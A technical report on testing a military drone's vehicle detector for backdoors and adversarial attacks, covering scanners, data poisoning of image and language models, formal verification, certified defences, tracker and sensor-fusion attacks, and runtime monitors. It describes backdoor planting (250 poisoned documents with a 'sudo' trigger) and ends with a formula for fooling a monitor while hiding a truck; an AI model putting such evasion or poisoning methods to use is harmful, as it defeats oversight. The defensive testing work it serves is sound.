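A model can develop a weakness like a backdoor without anyone planting it, for instance by learning to treat a road as evidence of a truck. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, and an opponent may be able to exploit them in the same way as planted backdoors.

To find candidates, the organisers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best scanners had misjudged. In the August 2022 object-detection round, 8 of the 72 clean detectors in the test set qualified. The share was between 4 and 14 per cent in most of the first twelve rounds, and three rounds had only one or two such models.

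These candidates tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models. A developer who makes the drone's detector more resistant to patches may therefore also make it more likely to set off a backdoor scanner. However, the pattern did not appear in every round, and the organisers did not establish that adversarial training caused the false alarms. A false alarm also does not prove that the model has a weakness an opponent could use.

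A method called Ex-Ray tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones in image classifiers. Suppose trigger inversion finds a patch that turns trucks into buses. If the patch looks like a row of windows, it may just add a feature that distinguishes buses from trucks. Ex-Ray compares the internal features that the patch changes with those that normally separate the two classes, and treats a large overlap as a sign of a natural trigger. It improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

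### What an alarm is worth

Even a good scanner will mostly raise false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of supplied models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

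The same scanner would look far better in a TrojAI round, where half the models are backdoored, because about 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The share of military suppliers' models that contain backdoors is unknown. When researchers tried TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be correct. A gap in the records of where a model came from would justify a higher starting estimate, and at 10 per cent, two in three alarms would be correct.

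If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 15 per cent would rise to about 77 per cent, provided the two scanners made their mistakes independently. They probably don't, since some clean models misled at least half of the teams. Two scanners that use different methods are therefore a better combination than two versions of the same one.

A model that passes may still have a backdoor. In the 1 per cent example, 10 of the 9,415 models that pass have one. Among models that pass, the risk is therefore about 1 in 940, down from 1 in 100 before scanning, assuming the scanner catches 90 per cent of the backdoors this attacker would use.

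### After an alarm

The tester should first keep the model out of service and preserve an exact copy. The next step depends on the kind of scanner, because weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, while trigger inversion supplies a pattern to try on the model.

For the drone, testers could paste the recovered pattern onto trucks in several hundred new images and record the miss rate. They should repeat the test with random patterns of the same size, and also run the images with the recovered pattern through a detector from another source. The supplied detector has a specific weakness if the recovered pattern hides 70 per cent of trucks from it, random patterns hide only 10 per cent, and the other detector is barely affected. Testers can then print the pattern and fly the drone over it, and search the supplier's training images for anything similar.

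Testers may never learn whether the weakness was deliberate. That affects whether to trust the supplier again, but an opponent can use an accidental weakness too, so the detector should not go into service with it either way. If no pattern works, the alarm was more likely false, although the search may have missed a complicated trigger. A commander might then accept the detector for routine patrols and use another for the most important searches.

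### Removing a backdoor

Replacing the model is the safest remedy, but getting a new detector may take months. Fine-tuning the old one on trusted images is quicker, though in early experiments with image classifiers, backdoors could survive it. Other methods delete the parts of the network that respond to the trigger, or train the model on randomly labelled images until it can no longer do its task and then retrain it on correctly labelled ones.

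TrojAI scored such repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after it. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A commander would want to see the two factors separately, since a trigger that still works about one time in five may be enough to hide a missile launcher.

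In a round on road-sign classifiers, simple pruning achieved a fidelity of 0.52 and left clean models only 51 per cent accurate. Repairing a clean model after a false alarm can therefore do more harm than the false alarm itself. The best method reported for that round adds a second network that corrects the model's internal signals. It reduced the trigger's success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or above, but its developers had trained it on 288 sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and it needed 300 reference images. In a separate comparison, using reference images from a different setting raised the trigger's success rate from 18 to 29 per cent.

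TrojAI ran no repair round for object detectors. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. After any repair, the drone's testers should scan the detector again and repeat its ordinary tests.

### Checking where the data and model came from

Checking where data came from can stop some tampering before a scanner is needed. A 2025 information sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, recommends verifying the origin of data during collection and checking its quality.

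The source of the images in a dataset can change after a developer has chosen the dataset. Some large image collections are lists of links to pictures on many websites, whose owners sometimes let their domain names expire. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired name and serve altered pictures to everyone who downloads the collection later. A developer can catch this by comparing each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with one from a trusted copy. This check does not detect images that were already poisoned when the trusted hash was calculated.

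Inspecting a sample of the training images also helps. If 250 of 118,287 images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. With 25 poisoned images the chance falls to about 19 per cent. The inspector still has to recognise the image as poisoned, which is easiest when a truck plainly has no box around it.

The buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design and ask the supplier to explain any difference. Testers should open the file on an isolated computer, because attackers have hidden ordinary malicious code in models on public repositories. An insider with legitimate access could plant a backdoor without breaking in, so testers should also ask who could change the training data and the model, and whether the supplier logged those changes.

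A very large training set does not necessarily dilute poisoned data, although developers sometimes assume it will. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports tests on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across that range. The same pattern held when the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

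ExecutiveGov reports that 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever the word "sudo" appeared. It also says this would work on a language model "of any size", but the largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters.

The experiments did not involve image detectors, so 250 is not an estimate of how many pictures an attacker would need. Unlike the word "sudo", an orange panel looks different depending on the light, distance and angle. Making a detector omit one kind of truck is also a different task from making a language model produce nonsense. Detector training sets vary widely in size too, and 250 images would be 0.2 per cent of a set of 118,287 but almost a third of a set of 780. To find the number for the drone, testers would have to poison copies of its training set with increasing numbers of images and measure when the trigger begins to work.

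## What formal verification and certified defences can guarantee

Attacks and backdoor scans can expose weaknesses in a detector, but if they find none, a better search still might. Formal verification can rule out specific weaknesses for a limited set of inputs. It proves mathematically that a model's output satisfies a stated property for every input in that set. If the proof is sound, no attacker can break the property with an input from the set.

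### The property to prove

Suppose the illustrative drone has photographed a truck, and testers want to prove that small changes to the image cannot hide it. They could write the property as:

for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the detector reports a truck at this position with a confidence of at least 0.5

Here x is the original image, x′ is an altered version and ε is the most any single value can change, as in the laboratory attacks. If ε is 1/255, each of the image's 1,228,800 values can go up one level, down one level or stay the same, which allows about 10 to the power 586,000 images.

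A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, analyses all those images together. It can return a proof or a counterexample, which is an image in the set in which the model misses the truck. It can also run out of time without an answer, which is not evidence either way.

The proof covers changes to one photograph. An image of the same truck taken a second later needs its own proof, so testers still have to sample images. If they drew 300 independent images at random from a season's flights and the verifier proved the property for 270, they could estimate that it is provable for about 90 per cent of such images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 87 to 93 per cent.

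### A two-neuron example

Neural networks consist of simple units called neurons. In the most common kind, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Consider a toy detector with one input, x, which is a change in brightness that the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Its two neurons compute:

n₁ = max(0, x) and n₂ = max(0, −x)

The detector reports a truck if its score, 1.5 − n₁ − n₂, is above zero. Testers want to prove that it always reports one.

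Exact solving checks each combination of neurons being on or off. If x is positive, n₁ equals x and n₂ is zero, so the score is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the score is 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. If x is zero, both neurons are off and the score is 1.5. No value of x turns both neurons on, so the lowest possible score is 0.5, which completes the proof. If the formula began with 0.8 instead of 1.5, the same method would find a counterexample at x = 1, where the score would be −0.2.

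Bound propagation is faster but less precise, because the verifier carries a range of possible values through the network instead of examining every case. In the toy detector, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct, but it is too low to prove that the score stays above zero. It is this low because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which no x can cause.

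Verifiers get tighter bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, n₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and n₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two limits, x cancels out and the total is 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5, which matches the exact answer.

In deeper networks, these bounds become looser with each layer, so a verifier may fail to prove a true property. It can then split the problem into smaller ones and calculate bounds for each, a method called branch and bound. Splitting the toy problem at x = 0 makes even the crude ranges sufficient for a proof. When x is positive, n₂ is zero and n₁ is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. The other half works the same way.

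### Why exact verification is hard

The number of cases can double with each neuron that the attacker can turn on or off. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 100 give up to 1.3 × 10³⁰. A neuron that stays on, or stays off, for every input in the set adds no cases. Proofs are easier when the permitted change to the input is small because fewer neurons can switch.

Better software is unlikely to remove this difficulty entirely. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". No known method solves every such puzzle quickly, and most experts think none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns these puzzles into neural networks. Half of each network checks the conditions,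 and the other half rejects any input that is not 0 or 1. A counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could verify every such network quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The argument concerns the worst case, but many individual problems are manageable. Four verifiers solved all 100 of the benchmark's networks, which had up to 100 inputs.

However, difficult cases do occur in practice. The competition's report also describes 60,000 attempts to verify image classifiers that their developers had trained to make proofs easier. Of these attempts, 2,994 had no answer after 1,000 seconds each, including 14 per cent of the attempts on one classifier.

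Such training also lowers accuracy. One of the classifiers was right on 84 per cent of small photographs, and the verifier could prove that it was both right and safe from changes of 2/255 on 66 per cent. For changes of 8/255, a classifier of the same design was right on 57 per cent and provably safe on 35 per cent. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison got almost all small photographs right.

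### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have held the verification competition every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026. The organisers run the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

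The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems, and some deliberately left out easy ones, so the share solved is not a success rate for ordinary images.

The table gives the best result for five of the benchmarks.

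| Task | Size of the network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 inputs | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 150,528 inputs, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit parameters | up to 12,288 inputs | 0 | 36 | 45 |
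| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million inputs | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The YOLO detector is the closest to the drone's, but much smaller. It takes 52 by 52 pixel images, so the drone's detector has about 151 times as many inputs. The benchmark's designers replaced most of the original network with a smaller one and trained it to resist attacks. The verifiers had an average of five minutes per image. A simple tool that used bound propagation without splitting proved only 8 of the 72 cases.

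The property for the YOLO detector requires the detector to keep reporting the object with enough confidence in at least one of its 845 candidate boxes. It does not forbid extra boxes, so a detector could satisfy it and still report vehicles that aren't there. The drone's testers would need to prove a separate property about false alarms.

The VGG16 result shows that a network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In some of the 18 VGG16 problems only one pixel can change, while in others all of them can. A large network can be easier to verify than a small one if its set of permitted input changes is smaller.

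The Collins Aerospace network has about as many inputs as the drone's detector. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its problems. Because a counterexample takes only one successful attack and a proof has to cover every input in the set, these results don't show whether any tool could complete a proof at that size.

Compressed models can also be difficult to verify. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, whose designers had reduced most parameters to one bit to suit low-power devices. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, reports that researchers have extended verification to quantised networks and to object detectors. The drone's testers should ask for a proof about the compressed detector rather than the laboratory version.

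### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. The winner gave one, while another tool gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Some wrong proofs from verification tools may go unnoticed. In one competition, a tool that came tenth overall claimed proofs for all 200 problems in a benchmark of small image classifiers, while the winner proved 123. The other 77 claims could be correct, but the competition had little chance of exposing them if they were wrong, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

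Rounding is another source of error. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The Department of Defense warns that many machine-learning models use relatively low-precision numbers. A score just above the threshold in the proof could fall below it on the drone. Testers can reduce this risk by requiring a safety margin, such as a proven confidence of 0.55 when the threshold is 0.5. Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require each tool to write out its proof in a form other software can check.

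### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a certified defence, so each output comes with a proven bound on the change to the input that it can withstand. It works with a model of any size, because it needs only the model's outputs. The usual version comes from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

The defence makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the model on all of them. It outputs the most common answer. For the drone, the question could be whether a truck is at a particular position, so the model answers yes or no for each copy.

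The guarantee depends on how much the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. Suppose the model answers "truck" for a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker changes the image by a distance d, the share of "truck" answers cannot fall below:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measured on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The function Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. "Truck" remains the majority answer while its share is above one half, which holds for any change smaller than the certified radius:

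R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Testers cannot know p exactly, so they use a lower bound calculated from the sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels all 100,000 noisy copies "truck". With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is at least 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. Applying the inverse function to this bound gives 3.81, and multiplying by 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.95.

At 20 milliseconds a pass, the calculation takes about 33 minutes per image. The drone would need to run it about 60,000 times faster to keep up with its camera.

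A radius of 0.95 also allows very little change. The attacker could alter the three colour values of one pixel by half the brightness range, a distance of 0.87, but doing the same to two pixels would exceed the radius. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the whole image, each value would change by less than a quarter of one brightness level.

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values. Changing each by half the brightness range gives a distance of √7,500 × 0.5, or about 43, which is 45 times the certified radius. Using a million copies would take five and a half hours and raise the radius only to about 1.09. More noise would also increase the radius, but to reach 43 with 100,000 copies, σ would have to be more than 11 times the full brightness range, and neither a person nor the detector could find a truck in such an image.

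Randomised smoothing is better suited to defending against faint changes to the image data than against physical changes such as paint on a truck. The guarantee applies to the detector's majority answer over many noisy copies of an image, not to a single run, so an operator who switched off the noise to save time would lose the guarantee.

### Defences certified against patches

Other certified defences give guarantees against any change confined to a small area. They suit a threat model in which the attacker can add one patch of limited size, with any pattern and in any position.

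Masking defences cover part of the image, run the classifier, and repeat this with the mask in other positions. The defender chooses the masks so that, for every possible patch, at least one mask covers it completely. The attacked image and the original are identical under that mask, so the patch has no effect there.

The defender does not know which mask covers the patch, but can find out by adding a second mask. The defence first applies each mask on its own and returns the original answer if no mask changes it. If some masks do change it, the defence adds a second mask to each of those images, trying every position. The answer should stay the same throughout if the first mask already covers the patch. If the first mask misses the patch, the second will cover it in one position and expose a wrong answer.

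This reasoning works if the classifier labels the image correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present, which testers can check in advance. The classifier's certified accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly and that meet this condition.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three defences on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. PatchCURE and the method the paper introduces, also called MRCert, use masks. VOT classifies many partial views of an image and combines the answers. Each photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, so a 16-pixel square patch covers 0.5 per cent of it and a 32-pixel square patch covers 2 per cent. The figures are percentages.

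| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy, 16-pixel patch | Certified accuracy, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4 to 81.6 | 63.5 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 39.5 |
| VOT | 71.4 | 50.9 | 41.2 |

Certified accuracy was much higher when the task was easier. On photographs of only ten kinds of object, PatchCURE reached 97 per cent against the smaller patch and 94 per cent against the larger one.

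PatchCURE has the best certified accuracy, but a user in the field cannot use it to determine whether the image they have just received is safe. Its check passes only if the answer stays the same with and without masks. If a patch has changed the answer, the mask that covers the patch changes it back, so the check fails even if the defence recovers the right label.

MRCert certifies images using up to four masks at a time. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 photographs with 16-pixel patches. Of the photographs where the attack fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35 per cent, while PatchCURE certified none. But PatchCURE labelled 68 per cent of all 500 correctly, compared with 62 per cent for MRCert. A user would have to decide whether knowing which labels to trust is worth a few more errors.

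A certified label can still be wrong. If a classifier calls a truck a bus under every combination of masks, the defence can certify "bus". Zhou and colleagues point out that attackers could exploit this in defences with low ordinary accuracy.

Some defences guarantee only a warning when a patch has changed the classifier's answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method from the same group that can give this guarantee even for some images the classifier gets wrong. For the drone, a warning could prompt an analyst to look at the picture, if the link can carry it.

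Certifying a standard set of 50,000 photographs with MRCert took 34 hours on one desktop graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per photograph. Zhou and colleagues quote 38 to 41 hours for comparable methods. They report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any photograph against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

### Masks and small vehicles

These results are for classifiers, and masking is harder to apply to the drone's detector. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists ObjectSeeker, a masking defence that other researchers published in 2023 to certify detectors against patches that hide objects. The small size of the trucks in the drone's images is a further problem.

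A grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 140 pixels wide, is enough to cover a patch of 40 by 40 pixels anywhere in the drone's image. Checking every mask and every pair of masks takes 666 passes, or about 13 seconds. But a truck seen from 100 metres is about 14 by 33 pixels, so a mask that covers the patch can also hide the whole truck. The detector would then correctly report no truck, and the defence could not certify the detection even if the image had no patch.

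Smaller masks leave more of the truck visible but require far more passes. To cover a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with masks 19 pixels wide, the defender needs 4,096 masks, which form about 8.4 million pairs. Checking every pair would take almost two days for one image. The defence is more practical when the drone flies low or zooms in, because the truck is then much larger than the mask. It fails if the pattern covers the whole truck, because any mask that removes the pattern also removes the truck.

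### Attacks outside the proven set

The main objection to formal guarantees is that a proof covers only the set of inputs that testers specified, and an opponent can choose an attack outside it. A camouflage net changes a truck's outline, its shadow and thousands of pixel values, often by large amounts. Testers could define a set large enough to include every such image, but it would also include images in which bare road has replaced the truck. The detector should report no truck in those, so the verifier could not prove that it reports a truck for every image in the set.

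Testers would therefore have to describe only the images that a net over a truck can produce, but nobody has a simple formula for every way the net can hang in changing light.

Verification also tends to leave out the system around the network. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that most methods examine only the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers studying automatic landing and lane-keeping have tried to connect camera images to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, but they generally rely on simplified models of how a camera forms an image or how a network interprets it.

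Some physical changes are easier to describe mathematically. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns small movements of a camera in a room. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional map to calculate the highest and lowest value each pixel could take during the movement. The best tools proved in 93 of 100 cases that the classifier's answer would not change, and found counterexamples in 6. However, the images were only 32 by 56 pixels, and the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the drone covers in less than a millionth of a second at 15 metres a second.

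Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the scene. In one benchmark, this generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance and the other four set the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly for every combination of those numbers within stated limits. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems, proving that the estimates were correct in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. This approach covers changes closer to those that matter in a real scene, but the proofs apply only to pictures the generator can produce, so they do not cover fog if the generator was not trained to produce it.

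### Proofs about smaller components

Verification is most useful for components with few inputs and clear rules. The aircraft collision-warning networks in the competition receive five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state exactly when the output must not advise a particular turn. In another benchmark, the best tools solved all 80 stability problems for a simulated four-rotor drone's controller, a network with 275 parameters and six inputs.

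The illustrative drone could use a small runtime monitor, a component that signals when the detector's output should not be trusted. Its rule might be to alert the analyst within two seconds if a truck disappears from the detections while the camera is still pointing at the truck's last position. Engineers could write the rule in ordinary code and prove that the code follows it for every possible sequence of detections, so the proof would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the detector's output.

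The guarantee does not cover trucks that the detector misses, and it holds only if the monitor has correct information about where the camera is pointing. Meeting the two-second limit also requires a working radio link. Without one, engineers could prove only that the drone creates and stores the alert.

### The Pentagon's case for formal methods

The Department of Defense recommends formal methods as a complement to physical testing. They can cover rare combinations that testers would not encounter in a simulation or a trial, and another team can check whether the first team applied them correctly. The department says that where formal methods work, they give more confidence than testing alone. They require a precise statement of the desired property, and writing one can expose a requirement that is too vague to prove, such as "the detector must be robust".

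The department suggests applying formal methods to the conventional software around a model as well. Engineers can check that the code preparing the training data always produces the format the next program expects. They can also check that programs running at the same time never get stuck waiting for one another. On the drone, such a fault could halt the detector while the camera and radio appeared to work normally.

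For the model itself, the department proposes starting with hazardous outputs. If analysts can identify a combination of outputs that would put a system in a dangerous state, they may be able to prove that the combination cannot occur. As an example of what is feasible, the guidebook cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. The VGG16 proofs in the 2026 competition covered a far larger network, but only for narrow properties.

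The department also explains why formal methods fit machine learning less well than ordinary software. Engineers can check a conventional program against its specification throughout development, but they can check a model's behaviour only after training it. The drone's developer would have to repeat the proofs after every retraining. Test teams would need specialist skills and software that many do not have.

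Physical trials can show whether a proof covers the attacks the drone will face. Testers can photograph a truck with and without a painted pattern, line up the two images and measure how much each pixel changed. If the proof covers changes of up to 8 brightness levels and the paint changes some pixels by 120, it does not cover the painted truck.

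## Testing the whole system, from sensors to analyst

A patch that hides a truck from the illustrative drone's detector in most images may not hide it from the analyst. The tracking software needs only a few detections, the thermal camera may pick up the engine's heat, and the analyst may spot the truck in the video. Later parts of the chain can also lose a truck that the detector found. To measure how often trucks will be missing from the map, testers have to attack the whole chain, because the detector's score is a poor guide.

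### From images to passes

Suppose the tracking software puts a vehicle on the map once the detector has found it in at least three of five successive images. If the detector finds the truck in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of a report is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five detections. A detection rate of 0.9 per image gives a 99 per cent chance of a report, a rate of 0.6 gives 68 per cent, and a rate of 0.2 gives 6 per cent. A patch that lowers the rate from 0.6 to 0.2 removes two-thirds of the detections but more than nine-tenths of the reports.

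But a truck usually stays in view for much longer than five images. In 30 seconds the drone records 900 images, or 180 separate groups of five. At a rate of 0.2, the chance that no group produces a report is about one in 46,000, so the truck will almost certainly reach the map at some point.

That result assumes the images are independent, but the same painted pattern appears in all of them. Suppose a second patch hides the truck in every image on four passes out of five and in no image on the fifth, perhaps because it fails when the sun is behind the drone. The detection rate is again 0.2 per image, but the system now misses the truck on 80 per cent of passes. The two patches would score the same in a laboratory test on single images, although the first is almost useless to the opponent and the second could hide most of a convoy.

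Testers should therefore run the images from each pass through the tracking software in order, and record whether the truck appears on the map and how long it takes to appear.

The three-in-five rule also filters out false alarms. If reflections make the detector report a vehicle at one spot in 1 per cent of images, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false report from any five images is about one in 100,000. The rule does not filter out an inflatable truck, because it looks like a truck in image after image.

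### Attacks on the tracker

A typical tracker uses each vehicle's last position and speed to predict where it will be in the next image. The tracker matches the prediction to the nearest new box, then uses that box to correct its estimate of the vehicle's position and speed. If no box matches, it continues the predicted path for a set time before deleting the track.

An attacker can exploit the prediction by moving a box slightly instead of removing it. From 100 metres up, each of the drone's pixels covers 18 centimetres of ground, so shifting the box by two extra pixels in each image adds almost 11 metres a second to the truck's apparent speed. If the tracker accepts that speed and the boxes then return to the truck, the predicted position is off by about 11 metres after one second, nearly two truck lengths. The tracker may no longer match the boxes to the old path, and the analyst sees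 a truck driving off in a direction it never took.

Yunhan Jia and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on driving videos in 2020. Their attack succeeded almost every time by altering three images on average, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. The attackers knew how the detector and tracker worked and could choose which images to alter, which is much harder with paint. But the result shows that adding a tracker does not necessarily make a system more robust, because the detector can recover within a tenth of a second while the tracker's error continues.

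When testers compare the map with the trucks' position recorders, they should also count paths that jump from one truck to another. They can then vary how long the tracker keeps an unmatched path. Keeping it longer helps the tracker follow a truck behind trees, but also leaves false paths on the map for longer.

### Combining two cameras

The drone could combine its colour and thermal cameras by running a detector on each and comparing the results. Under an "either" rule, it reports a truck if at least one camera detects it, and under a "both" rule, only if both do. If each camera misses 10 per cent of trucks, and the misses are independent, the "either" rule misses 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

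The table shows the percentage of trucks that the system misses when an attack raises a camera's miss rate to 90 per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Attack on one camera | Attack on both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either camera | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Both cameras | 19 | 91 | 99 |

If an opponent defeats one camera to hide a truck, the "either" rule still works about as well as the other camera alone, but the "both" rule misses the truck. The "both" rule is better against decoys. If an inflatable truck fools the colour detector 90 per cent of the time and the thermal detector 10 per cent, the "either" rule reports it 91 per cent of the time and the "both" rule 9 per cent. Adding a heater that fools the thermal detector 90 per cent of the time raises the "both" rule's figure to 81 per cent. The unit therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about missing hidden trucks or reporting decoys,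 or show single-camera detections on the map with a different symbol.

The two cameras may fail on the same trucks, so testers should check how the thermal camera did on those that the colour camera missed. If each camera missed 100 of 1,000 trucks, and 40 of those were the same trucks, the joint miss rate is 4 per cent, four times the 1 per cent expected if the misses were independent.

Researchers have found several attacks that affect more than one sensor. In 2023, Xingxing Wei and colleagues designed a single patch to hide people from both colour and thermal cameras. They optimised the patch's outline because shapes appear in both kinds of image, while printed colours do not appear in thermal images. The patch fooled one type of detector in 73 per cent of tests and another in 69 per cent, and it also worked in physical trials. The team tested it only on pedestrian detectors, and did not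 test whether it could hide trucks with hot engines from airborne sensors.

Self-driving cars combine cameras with laser ranging, or lidar. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues computed shapes that would hide a roadside object, such as a traffic cone, from both sensors at once. More than 90 per cent of their attacks succeeded, and a 3D-printed object also fooled real sensors. In simulated drives, the car hit the object every time. The researchers knew the software in detail, as the battalion would if it had captured a drone.

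An opponent may also need to attack only one sensor if the fusion software relies on it too heavily. Junjie Shen and colleagues (2020) sent false satellite-navigation signals to software that combined navigation signals, lidar and motion sensors to locate a car. They waited until the software assigned high uncertainty to its other sensors, then increased the false signal quickly. In tests on recorded sensor data rather than moving cars, the attack, given two minutes and well-chosen settings, shifted the estimated position far enough to drive a car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts. A similar attack on the drone would put real trucks in the wrong place on the map.

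Fusion is harder to analyse when one model produces a single answer from both images. The model may have learned to rely on the colour camera by day, so the thermal camera adds little protection. Testers can check this by blanking each camera in turn on ordinary images and measuring how much performance falls. They should also check what the system does when a laser dazzles one camera. A blinded camera produces no detections, so under the "both" rule the map would go empty unless the software detects the failure.

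DARPA's SABER exercises will require red teams to consider several sensors. A simpler trial for the drone needs four groups of passes, over trucks that are untreated, trucks with a pattern aimed at the colour camera, trucks with a cover that blocks heat, and trucks with both. Forty passes in each group would take 16 flying hours at ten passes an hour. The drone should record each camera's detections separately. Suppose the pattern raises the colour camera's miss rate to 90 per cent, while the thermal camera still misses only 10 per cent and the system misses 25 per cent. Then the fault probably lies in how the software combines the two cameras' detections, or the thermal camera tends to fail on the same passes as the colour camera.

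### What a runtime monitor can check

One common kind of runtime monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs. Developers run thousands of ordinary images through the detector and record the average and spread of its internal values. In flight, the monitor measures how far each new image's values lie from that average and warns the operator if the distance exceeds a threshold.

If developers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary images exceed it, the drone will produce 1,080 false warnings an hour. Requiring 20 unusual images within one second would remove isolated false warnings, but a bank of haze would still set off the monitor for minutes. The monitor could also miss a patch that fills only 0.4 per cent of the image, because the patch may hardly change an average over the whole image. The monitor can divide the image into 64 tiles and check each one, but each image then has 64 chances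 of producing a false warning.

Other monitors flag inconsistencies, such as a truck-sized hot object on the thermal camera where the colour detector reports nothing, or a truck that vanishes in the middle of an open road. These checks are useful against hidden vehicles because they do not need the detector to report anything first.

Physical plausibility is easier to check for false vehicles than for missed ones. A truck seen from 100 metres should be about 33 pixels long, so a box of 100 pixels is suspicious. A path that jumps 200 pixels between two images implies a speed of more than 1,000 metres a second. A map can rule out trucks in the middle of a lake. These rules do not catch a well-made inflatable truck parked beside a road, and they cannot check the size or speed of a truck that the detector never reported.

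The most important measure of a monitor is the rate of silent failures, in which the system misses a truck and gives no warning. If the detector misses 60 of 100 patched trucks and the monitor warns on 45 of those 60, the monitor cuts the silent failure rate from 60 per cent to 15 per cent. Testers should report that rate together with the number of false warnings an hour and the delay before each correct warning, because a warning that arrives after the convoy has crossed the bridge is of no use to the commander.

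### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker who knows about the monitor can include it in the calculation of the pattern:

minimise C(x + δ) + λ·A(x + δ)

Here C is the detector's confidence that image x contains a truck after the attacker adds the change δ, A is the monitor's alarm score, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. The attacker uses the gradients of both terms to search for a pattern that hides the truck while keeping the alarm score low.

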